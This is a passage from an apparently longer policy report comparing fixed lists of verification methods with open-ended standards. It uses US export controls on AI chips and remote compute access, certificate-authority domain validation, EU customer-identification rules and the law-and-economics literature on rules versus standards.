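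A list of methods differs from a list of approved companies, although regulators often combine them. Suppose one rule accepts a report from any inspector who draws 59 random serial numbers and finds the chips, and another accepts any report from one of four named audit firms. A new inspection firm can comply with the first rule on its first day, but needs the regulator's approval to qualify under the second. The second rule also may leave nobody outside the four firms knowing what they do during an inspection. The regulator vets the firms once and then relies largely on their reputations, so a firm can change owners or lower its standards and stay on the list.

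### The US foundry rule of January 2025

The closest example in AI governance concerns chip factories. A foundry often can't tell how powerful a chip will be after packaging, so BIS (2025) put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted data centre chip. The manufacturer can overturn this presumption only through one of three listed routes. The customer's own assurance isn't enough, because a shell company could misstate what its chip does.

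The first route depends on who designed the chip. If the designer is on a government list of approved designers, the foundry can accept the designer's own performance figures. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. A designer that isn't on the list may still be "authorised" if it is based in Taiwan or one of certain countries, most of which belong to the same export control agreements as the United States. It must have no ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter with a completed know-your-customer form. The form includes questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination, and an unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

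The second route depends on a measurement. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most large AI chips need, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry calculates the count for each piece of silicon as

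approximate transistors = transistors per mm² × area in mm²

and adds up the pieces in the package. Suppose a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A piece of 240 mm² then counts as 24 billion and passes, while a package with two of them counts as 48 billion and fails. The formula uses the density that the process can achieve, so a customer can't lower the count by claiming to have left part of the silicon empty.

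The third route uses the same count and limits, but an outside packaging company provides the attestation. That company must be on a second government list, which began with 24 names, so this route requires both an approved method and an approved company. The first route relies almost entirely on a list of companies, since the government trusts an approved designer to describe its own product. The second comes closest to relying only on a list of methods, although only a foundry can use it.

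BIS says it chose these measures because manufacturers can verify them. A foundry knows which process it used and can learn the final transistor count from the packaging company. BIS uses the count as a proxy for performance, which it wants to control but a foundry often can't check.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, decides which companies join or leave the two lists. It considers their export record, ownership, customers and ability to prevent diversion, and may ask for a site visit first. A company whose ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country can't join. Approved companies must report any material change, and the government can suspend or remove them. Adding a fourth route would require BIS to amend the rule.

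BIS soon fell behind in updating the approved list. It had planned to treat a designer as authorised from 13 April 2026 only if the designer had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. Shortly before then, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

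### The routes that BIS removed in November 2026

The rule that restricted remote access in November 2026 also narrowed the foundry list. According to National Law Review, only the first route remains if the chip's designer is in Malaysia, Singapore, one of the other three countries that the rule newly made subject to licences, or certain other country groups that include China and Russia. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. Either condition is enough, so a Singapore design firm with a German parent loses the second and third routes.

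The Bureau of Industry and Security said it made the change because the government needs oversight of companies in these countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes the scheme the change is meant to stop. A Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, splits a design into chips that each stay below the transistor limit, and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. Every attestation in such a scheme could be accurate. The packaging company's transistor count would be correct, but it wouldn't show who was behind the order or what the buyer meant to do with several small chips.

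The change also affects honest companies. 이 notes that the two routes mainly served small and medium-sized designers that lacked approved status, and that Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 approved packagers. The approved packagers' transistor counts are as reliable as before, but a foundry can no longer use them for a Malaysian designer. Even if that designer's camera chip had 5 billion transistors, far below the limit, the foundry would have to presume that it is a restricted AI chip.

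BIS added a further licence requirement for restricted chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chips are going. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of designers based in Israel, who can't become authorised because of their location. They face immediate disruption unless the committee has already approved them. Morrison Foerster reports that the whole rule took effect on publication and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so companies that lost a permitted method can object only afterwards.

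Few AI rules yet list methods for verifying compute providers. The foundry rule's methods are for verifying chips and their designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on exports to China calls for exporters to certify that the recipient checks its remote users rigorously, but it doesn't specify how. The data centre part of the November rule also leaves the method largely open. Only examples from outside AI show what happens to a list of verification methods over many years.

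### Certificate authorities and "any other method"

A certificate authority is a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that they have reached a genuine website. Before issuing one, it must verify that the applicant controls the web domain, such as example.com. If it makes a mistake, an impostor can run a convincing copy of someone else's site and read what visitors send.

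Certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common rules in an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum. Its Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012, named six ways to verify control of a domain. The authority could, for example:

- match the applicant with the domain's registered owner
- contact the owner using details from the company that registered the domain or from WHOIS, a public directory of domain owners
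- email a standard mailbox such as admin@ or hostmaster@ at the domain
- accept a letter of authorisation
- ask the applicant to make an agreed change to a page on the site

A seventh entry allowed any other method if the authority kept documented evidence that the method gave at least as much assurance as the first six. The authority, whose fee came from the applicant, initially judged whether a method met this standard.

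The seventh entry had good uses. For example, it let authorities check for a change to a domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find a website, before the forum had named that method. This is a strong check because normally only someone in charge of a domain can change those records.

But certificates did not show which method the authority had used, and the forum had worded some of the named methods loosely. In 2015 WoSign, a Chinese authority, issued a certificate for github.com to someone who controlled only his own page under GitHub's domain. WoSign had also let applicants prove control through almost any network port, so an ordinary user of a shared server might have passed as its owner. In June 2016 the Dutch security firm Computest found that StartCom, another authority, let applicants choose where on a website to place their proof. Anyone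 who could upload a file to a large file-sharing site might have obtained a certificate for the whole site.

The catch-all clause may not have been the only cause in these cases, because WoSign's and StartCom's checks resembled one of the listed methods, changing a web page. A vague entry on a list can leave the verifier nearly as much freedom as a catch-all.

The forum dealt with both problems in Ballot 169, which it adopted in August 2016. Its sponsors mainly wanted to replace "any other method" with specific ones. The new list had ten methods, including a change to DNS records, and described them more precisely. An applicant who proved control through a web page, for instance, had to put the proof in a set place on the site, and the authority had to connect through one of a few standard ports. These details addressed the flaws at StartCom and WoSign.

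The forum took another year to delete the catch-all for good. Some members claimed to hold patents on methods in the new list, and in January 2017 the forum removed several methods and kept the catch-all, "any other method", in the meantime. Before the dispute ended, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told authorities to use only the ten methods of Ballot 169 by July 2017 if they wanted Firefox to keep trusting them. In September 2017, Ballot 190 restored the missing methods and removed the catch-all.

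### Removing methods that turned out to be weak

The forum soon had to remove methods from its list. In February 2018 it passed Ballot 218, which banned two of the oldest methods as of 1 August that year. The first let an authority compare the applicant's name with that of the domain's registered owner without contacting the owner, so an impostor could pass by giving the name of a well-known company. The second relied on a letter of authorisation, which an impostor could forge. Some authorities wanted to fix the first method, but the browser makers and enough of the other authorities voted to remove both.

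Another method relied on a test certificate that the applicant installed on the server. In January 2018 the security researcher Frans Rosén showed that some hosting companies put many customers on one server and let any of them install a certificate with another customer's name on it. One customer could then pass the check for another's domain. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, switched off its version of the check within a day. The forum did not replace the corresponding method on its list until August 2020.

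The WHOIS method failed because the directory was unreliable. In September 2024 researchers at the security firm watchTowr paid $20 for an expired domain that had once hosted the directory for all addresses ending in .mobi. Some systems still looked up .mobi addresses there. When the researchers put their email address in the directory entry for microsoft.mobi, at least one authority offered to send the confirmation message to them. They stopped before obtaining a certificate. Two months later the forum voted to phase out the WHOIS methods.

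| Weakness | Public demonstration | When the forum's rules stopped allowing it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated WHOIS directories | September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 months |
| Test certificates on shared servers | January 2018 | August 2020 | 2 years 7 months |
| Checks from a single point on the internet, which an attacker can fool by rerouting traffic | August 2018 | September 2025 | 7 years 1 month |
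| Emails to standard mailboxes | March 2015 | March 2028 (planned) | 13 years |

The mailbox method has lasted longest despite a simple flaw. In 2015 a man in Finland registered hostmaster@live.fi as his personal address with Microsoft's email service, and an authority accepted the address as proof that he controlled Microsoft's domain live.fi. Email providers can prevent this by reserving such names, which may be why the forum allowed the method for so long.

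A named method can also fail because of a programming mistake. In January 2017 the authority GoDaddy revoked nearly 9,000 certificates after finding a bug in the software that looked for a secret code on the applicant's website. The software also accepted error pages, and many websites repeat the requested address, which contained the code, in their error messages. The applicant could therefore pass without changing anything on the site.

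### Two ways to verify a customer in the EU

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, contains a much shorter list. Banks and the other businesses it covers must verify a customer's identity in one of two ways. They can use an identity document, passport or equivalent, with information from reliable and independent sources where relevant, or they can use an electronic identity that meets the EU's standards for a "substantial" or "high" level of assurance. The regulation doesn't cover chip sellers or cloud companies as such.

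The list is partly open because the regulation doesn't name the "reliable and independent sources" that banks can use. Companies have no passports, so a bank will depend mostly on these sources to verify them. The regulation leaves the details to technical standards, which the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority drafts and the European Commission adopts. The authority can therefore help decide what counts as a reliable source, but adding a third way to verify customers would need a vote by the European Parliament and the member states.

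The rules are looser still for beneficial owners, who are harder to verify. A bank can use either of the two listed methods or take "reasonable measures" to get the information from the customer or other reliable sources. It can use public registers, but it can't rely only on the central registers of beneficial owners, which largely repeat what companies have filed. The lawmakers named exact methods for checking a person's identity but left more to the bank's judgement when it has to find out who is behind a company. Anyone who drafts a list for compute providers will probably have to do something similar.

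### What the lists gained and what they cost

BIS wrote the foundry rule partly because companies had asked for clearer guidance on whether a chip exceeded the performance limits. It calls the result "objective, bright-line rules". A foundry can count transistors before it accepts an order, and it knows that a chip with 29 billion transistors passes and one with 31 billion doesn't. But the rules are predictable only until the list changes. A Malaysian designer that planned a product around the second or third route lost that route within days of the announcement.

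The certificate rules made audits easier to compare. An authority must record which method it used for each domain and under which version of the requirements. An auditor can then check a certificate's record against the text that applies to every authority. Under the catch-all, auditors had to decide whether an unfamiliar method was as good as the named ones, and they could reasonably disagree.

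A list also lets the people who maintain it fix a flaw for everyone at once. After the .mobi discovery, the forum voted to make every authority stop using WHOIS by the same date. If the rules had only required authorities to use adequate methods, each would have decided for itself whether the discovery mattered, and those with the weakest checks might have been the last to act.

The dates in the table are the best evidence of lag, but they overstate it, because a closed list limits which methods an authority may rely on without stopping it from adding further checks. Let's Encrypt began checking domains from several points on the internet in 2020, five years before the forum required it. The delay mattered mainly for customers of slower authorities and for anyone whose site an impostor could attack through one of them.

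A list can also exclude a better method until the people who maintain the list add it. If the forum's list had been truly closed in 2012, no authority could have relied on a change to DNS records until the forum added that method four years later, although it was stronger than several of the original six. The seventh entry prevented this, but it also admitted worse methods. Under the foundry rule, an Israeli or Malaysian designer can similarly no longer rely on a transistor count from an approved packager, even if the count is accurate.

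Rules that list permitted methods also lead to disputes over what goes on the list. A company that owns a listed method may be able to charge everyone who uses it, and a dispute over patent claims made in 2016 and 2017 delayed the forum's reform by months. Authorities also argued over whether to keep methods that their customers found convenient. A list of companies gives even more reason to lobby, because each place on it is worth money to one particular company. There is no public evidence that lobbying decided who joined BIS's lists, but a designer that wants to keep using an advanced foundry now has a strong reason to lobby in Washington. If there were a list of approved location checks for AI chips, the firms that sell such checks would lobby to have theirs included.

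### How far a compute provider resembles a domain

A chip's timed reply is the closest match to a domain check. In both cases the verifier sends a fresh random value, and only someone who controls the domain or holds the chip's key can respond correctly. The check takes little effort, and the verifier can repeat it often. A list of methods for locating chips could therefore borrow much from the certificate rules, including fresh values, fixed response procedures and a record of the method used for each check.

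Ownership of a compute provider is harder to prove than control of a domain. An applicant proves control of a domain by doing something with it, but a compute provider often has to prove a negative, for instance that no company in Shanghai directs it, and no action by the provider can prove that. The certificate industry had a milder version of this problem when it tried to verify companies as well as domains. For an "extended validation" certificate, an authority must confirm that the applicant is a legally registered business, using methods that the forum lists. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate, for less than $200 in total. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware. The checks were accurate, since Carroll's company did exist, but browsers at the time displayed the same company name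 for both.

The forum also learns about its failures more easily than a chip regulator would. Authorities enter nearly all new certificates in public logs, so a domain owner can discover a false one, and researchers can test an authority by applying for a certificate themselves. Compute contracts are confidential, and few researchers can order 750 advanced chips to see whether the seller asks the right questions. A weak method could therefore stay on a list for compute providers for years before outsiders noticed.

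Mistakes are also easier to undo with certificates than with hardware. An authority can revoke a false certificate within a day, and new certificates last at most 200 days, so the applicant soon has to prove control again. Browser makers can also stop trusting an authority through a software update, as they did with WoSign and StartCom after 2016. A seller that wrongly approves a compute provider can't take back a server that has already reached Shenzhen, and the hardware will work for years.

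## Rules that leave the method open

A seller that can't take back a delivered server has to ask the right questions before shipping. An open-ended clause leaves the seller to decide what those questions are. In November 2026 the United States took this open-ended approach to finding out who uses a provider's chips.

### What an open-ended clause contains

The clause needs a standard of assurance, which can refer either to what the verifier believes or to the evidence it holds. If a rule forbids a seller to ship chips that it believes a Shanghai company will use, a seller that asks no questions has no such belief and complies. The same seller would break a rule that required it to hold evidence of who will use the chips. Regulators who base a rule on belief therefore usually add a duty to ask.

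Under an open-ended clause, the verifier also has to judge whether a check meets the standard, whereas the people who write a closed list judge each method before anyone uses it. A regulator or court may review the verifier's judgment years later. By then they may know that the chips ended up in Shanghai, which can make a check that seemed adequate at the time look careless.

Good records matter more when a rule leaves the method open. A foundry that relies on a transistor count mainly has to document the count, while a seller that chose its own method also has to show why it thought the method was good enough: what it asked, who answered, which documents it saw and how it dealt with contradictions.

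The clause must also specify what happens when a check fails or gives no answer. The verifier might have to refuse the customer, apply for a licence or watch the account more closely. The rule can also shift the burden of proof, so that the law treats a verifier without an answer as if it knew the worst possible answer to be true.

A rule can specify one method and leave another open. The US policy of January 2026 on H200-class chips for China leaves the content of the recipient's KYC procedures open, but according to the Federal Register, a qualified outside laboratory must confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. Laboratories can measure a chip's performance, while nobody has an equally reliable procedure for finding out who is behind a remote account.

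### When section 744.24 requires a licence

The November rule deals with remote access in section 744.24 of the export regulations. That section requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing "to or for" restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

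National Law Review worked out roughly how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The new threshold will also cover fewer machines as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

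Only computing that restricted companies receive counts toward the threshold, so a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without exceeding it. It is less clear whether two unrelated Chinese customers count together. If each rents 400 H100s, each receives 6,332,800 TPP, and together they receive 12,665,600. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Katten advises providers to track each customer group against the threshold. WilmerHale describes the total as the access received by companies within the rule's scope, which suggests adding customers together, as a cautious provider would.

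The count also covers linked data centres, which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in Seoul if it runs both sites as a single pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers from the rest. The firm also regards the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in public comments.

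The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the customer that logs in. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company. If a Singapore developer rents 800 H100s to build a model for a Shanghai carmaker, the provider is in much the same position as if the carmaker had rented them. Providing models is a much wider category. A developer may license one model to a hundred companies, one of them in Shanghai, and it is hard to say how much of the computing was for the Shanghai company.

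The rule's only exclusion based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. Katten found a contradiction, because the rule excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but BIS states in its introduction that their operators may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

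The rule doesn't cover renting from data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because nobody has exported those chips. Section 744.24 wouldn't stop a Chinese company that lost access to 800 H100s in Osaka from renting the same number in Texas.

### How silence becomes knowledge

"Knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. A seller that strongly suspects the truth but avoids confirming it may therefore have knowledge. Under Section 744.24, a seller must also "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own KYC checks to show that it lacks knowledge. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the centre's customers.

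If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it, the seller is presumed to know of a restricted use and has to obtain a licence or give up the sale. This is nearly the same legal position as that of a seller that knows a Shanghai company will use the chips.

The presumption applies whether a provider refuses to give information or cannot give it. If it covered only refusals, a provider could avoid it by never asking its customers anything. But it also affects an honest provider whose contracts forbid it to reveal who its customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need.

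The seller has to work out what would resolve a red flag. Sometimes arithmetic may be enough. The Johor hall has a total of 4,576,000 TPP, so it can't supply 12,000,000 TPP to anyone unless it is linked to other sites. For a larger hall, an independent auditor could read the confidential contracts and certify the amount of capacity that restricted companies rent, without naming them. BIS might still consider the report insufficient, and the seller might learn this only after shipping. A seller that wants more certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, but both take time.

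The seller also has to collect more information than it needs to decide whether the licence requirement applies, because that requirement depends on headquarters, while the duty to ask covers ownership and control. If the owner of a company run from Singapore lives in Shenzhen, the seller has to record the owner in its KYC file, but the company may not be restricted. Law firms disagree about whether ownership or control can trigger the restriction, so a seller could get different answers about the same customer. Jones Day describes the restriction as covering companies that people or firms in China own or control, whereas Katten describes a test based on headquarters. Holland & Knight thinks that BIS's note on knowledge appears to stretch "ultimate parent" to include control.

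### One sale from start to finish

Suppose Tanjung Compute plans a second hall, in Osaka, with 100 servers containing 800 H100s, a total of 12,665,600 TPP. A Taiwanese firm will build the servers with chips from Nvidia. The Dubai reseller has agreed to rent the whole hall, and its only customer is still the developer whose parent company is in Shanghai.

Nvidia and the server maker both have to find out what the chips are for. The rule still applies to American chips built into a Taiwanese server. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value. But as Katten explains, suppliers cannot rely on this exemption when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

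The server maker asks Tanjung for its KYC file. The file correctly identifies the reseller, its directors and its owners in Dubai, but not the reseller's customer. The server maker can hardly regard this as sufficient, because a reseller has no use for 800 chips itself and the rule covers indirect access. It asks Tanjung who will use the chips. Tanjung asks the reseller, which replies that its contracts are confidential, so the server maker now has presumed knowledge.

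If the reseller does name the developer, the server maker has actual knowledge and needs a licence. BIS would consider the application case by case. The developer would have a worse chance of buying the same servers than of renting them, because BIS normally presumes that it will refuse direct sales to restricted companies, except for some less powerful chips.

If the reseller's customer is a Japanese hospital group and the file proves it, the server maker can ship without a licence. But it must notify Tanjung under section 744.24(e) that any later restricted use will require BIS's authorisation, as described in Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). It must also tell Tanjung to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review.

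A year later, the hospital group leaves and the Shanghai developer's subsidiary takes over the hall. The chips haven't been moved or sold, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must obtain it, even if they played no part in the original shipment. The server maker's own duty depends on what it knew when it sold the servers, but it still has a reason to watch for such changes because Tanjung may place another order. Katten recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale and give the right to audit, suspend and terminate the service.

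Such a change can be small. Restricted customers that use 750 H100s have 11,874,000 TPP, and one more eight-chip server brings them to 12,000,656. Cloud customers can add servers by the hour, so an operator near the threshold needs a running total as well as an annual review.

Providers that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. WilmerHale points out that BIS hasn't said which prohibition the licence would lift or defined the "significant" computing power the deadline refers to, although the term appears to refer to the threshold.

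### The exemption for American buyers

If Tanjung built the new hall in Johor instead of Osaka, the seller would need a licence whatever the chips were for. The November rule introduced licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. When BIS reviews applications, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Department can add countries to the group and has said it will consider import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion.

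The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent depends on the seller's monthly report to BIS. The report lists the parties to the sale, their ultimate parents, any additional end users and the destination. It also gives the product's name, product code, export classification and TPP, along with the quantity and date. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. A seller that completed a sale on 30 November 2026 had one day to file, while a seller that completed one on 1 December had until 4 January.

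The reports should help BIS reconcile chip counts, because they show how many chips each American buyer received in each country. But National Law Review's list of their contents does not include serial numbers. BIS could still ask for more information. It warns on its web page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, that the reporting instructions for the rule's exclusions may change.

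The exemption removes only the requirement based on the chips' destination. WilmerHale notes that Section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies operate. An American cloud company could receive 10,000 H100s in Johor without a licence, but would need one to rent 758 of them to a Chinese company.

### Whether BIS can regulate renting

For years, BIS held that renting out computing capacity was outside the export rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

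BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law by November. WilmerHale says BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute, and finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule it then issued without one.

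BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". It argues that since companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, they shouldn't be able to reach the same chips over a network. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), makes the same case, using the Trump administration's term for AI. It describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

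The legal case looks strongest at the point of sale. Export controls have long restricted goods according to their intended use, and a server shipped to Osaka is plainly an export. Renting out chips that are already in Osaka is a harder case. The export rules define a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or end user of an item, and BIS can argue that a new tenant is a new user. An operator can reply that it is still using the chips to sell computing, and that the tenant receives only results. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court, so judges might consider this argument only after BIS has penalised someone.

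Since 17 November 2023, the export rules have required a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS now says that phrase always covered chips that such a company bought indirectly, and chips in a data centre where it was the remote user of more than 50 per cent of the computing. It says companies that broke this requirement should voluntarily disclose the violation.

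The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply to this older control. The Shanghai developer uses the whole Johor hall, so on BIS's reading the hall's modern chips may have needed a licence from the start, even though their total is far below the new threshold. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Those assertions are hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which companies could read. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before they disclose anything.

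### Identifying foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more detailed rule that left the method open. American cloud companies would have had to set up a programme to identify all their foreign customers, however little they rented. The proposal specified the information to collect, including each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, the information also included its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of it or had substantial control over it.

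The cloud company would then choose how to verify this. It could use documents, such as a passport or certificate of incorporation, or non-documentary checks, such as contacting the customer, comparing its answers with a public database or asking other firms for references. It could also combine the two. Its choice would have to reflect the risk, judged from factors such as the type of account and how the customer opened it, and the company would have to form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. American banks have worked under a similar standard since 2003.

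The proposal also allowed a more gradual response to a failed check than section 744.24 does. Each company had to decide in advance when it would refuse to open an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when it would close an account or monitor it more closely. A small customer with an expired passport might keep a limited service for a week. The server maker in the Osaka sale has no similar intermediate option, because it can't switch the chips off once they have left.

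The two rules also put the duty on different companies. The 2024 proposal covered American cloud companies and required them to make sure their foreign resellers identified customers too. It would not have covered Tanjung, which neither belongs to an American cloud company nor resells for one. The November rule applies to Tanjung through the chips it buys.

Public comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and the Commerce Department had not adopted a final version when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the proposed reports on foreign customers who train large models. The identification programme rested on an older order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 and which the revocation did not affect. The Commerce Department could therefore still return to that part without new legislation.

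### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of technology open. Tom Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate and Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025. As introduced, it defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require such mechanisms on advanced chips before export. The mechanisms would have to verify the chips' location "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate".

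The definition would allow timed replies signed with an existing key, a new secure processor or perhaps a tracking device fixed to the server. It would let companies comply with software alone if the Commerce Department found the software appropriate. Any method would still have to verify location, so a tool that recorded only who had logged in would not qualify.

Commerce would make the first judgement about what is feasible, whereas under section 744.24 each seller makes its own. Commerce could also verify where exported chips are, however it thought appropriate, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Exporters would have to promptly report any credible information they received about diversion or tampering. The bill leaves the choice of technique open but makes Commerce the central judge, so all sellers could end up using the same few techniques. Commerce and the Defense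 Department would later study whether to require further mechanisms.

Both this bill and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse unless they become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### New methods and uncertain standards

An open-ended clause lets a verifier use a better method as soon as it exists. Nvidia, for example, could require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence without waiting for BIS to add the tool to a list. Sellers could immediately use the tool's records to support their inquiries under section 744.24.

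Open wording also lets a seller match its checks to the risk. A university that orders 64 H100s for its own laboratory can't come near the threshold, so a few questions should be enough. An unknown company that orders 5,000 for a reseller needs a full investigation. Katten's warning signs for lenders and data centre owners likewise single out riskier cases: large dedicated clusters, opaque resellers or brokers, affiliates under Chinese control, and capacity spread over linked sites. A closed list that required the same three documents from every buyer would be excessive for the university and probably inadequate for the unknown company.

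Leaving the method open has created a lot of uncertainty about the November rule. The first law firm analyses disagree over which companies are restricted and, apparently, over whether to add their customers' computing together. BIS may clarify some of this in response to public comments, but the rule is binding in the meantime. The Semiconductor Industry Association had already asked BIS in 2024 how sellers should establish where a customer has its headquarters.

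Uncertain standards also lead to uneven checks. One server maker may accept a signed declaration that Tanjung has no restricted customers, while another asks for the contracts and payment records. Both can believe they have enough information. BIS can partly correct this by notifying individual companies that they need a licence for particular sales. But it must first learn that a check was weak, and the weakest checks are the least likely to produce anything that would alert it.

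Sellers may also turn away honest providers. In a hypothetical example, 100 providers each order more than 1,000 H100s. Four secretly serve restricted companies above the threshold, and 20 of the other 96 have contracts that prevent them from identifying their customers. Three of the four dishonest providers refuse to answer, and the fourth supplies a convincing false file. A seller that rejects everyone who doesn't answer turns away 23 providers, 20 of them honest, and still supplies the one with the false file. The seller would do better to help the 20 answer another way, such as with an auditor's certificate, but the rule doesn't guarantee that BIS will accept one.

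Providers can avoid some of these refusals by rewriting their contracts so that customers agree to disclosure. Katten advises lenders to add export control checks to their lending decisions and to treat violations as a default. If lenders do this, providers may change their contracts sooner, because they would have a reason to obtain the information before ordering any chips. If most lenders and sellers come to ask for the same documents, those documents will become an industry standard. Checks would then be more consistent, but the standard would not bind BIS, which could still find a seller's information insufficient.

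## How each kind of rule holds up against gaming

Economists who study law distinguish between rules, whose content the government fixes in advance, and standards, whose content an official or judge decides afterwards. A speed limit of 80 km/h is a rule in this narrow sense, and a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. A closed list of verification methods works like a rule, and an open-ended clause works like a standard.

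### Deciding in advance or afterwards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the same question comes up. The government does the research behind a precise rule once. Under a standard, everyone who has to comply and everyone who judges them must repeat some of that research.

Suppose it costs $2 million to test verification methods and agree on a list. Checking a provider against the list then costs $2,000 in legal and expert time, compared with $12,000 to work out from scratch what would be adequate for that provider. The list saves $10,000 a check, so the regulator breaks even after 200 checks. If the methods go out of date every two years, it has two years to make those checks. Location checks could easily reach that number, because the same question arises with every large shipment. Unusual loans that might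 give a foreign lender control seldom take the same form twice, so it makes more sense to judge each one when it arises.

Kaplow also distinguished the timing of a decision from its complexity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's foundry rule is complicated, with three routes and two lists of companies, but a foundry can work through it before accepting an order. "Take due care" is only three words, but a court may need weeks to decide what it required.

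Kaplow assumed that regulators could find out what compliance would cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, asked what happens when only the companies know. In their example, a regulator decides whether banks must hold more capital. The benefit to everyone else, b, is greater than the cost to some banks, L, but smaller than the cost to others, H. A regulator that decides in advance should demand more capital only if the share of low-cost banks exceeds

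(H − b) / (H − L)

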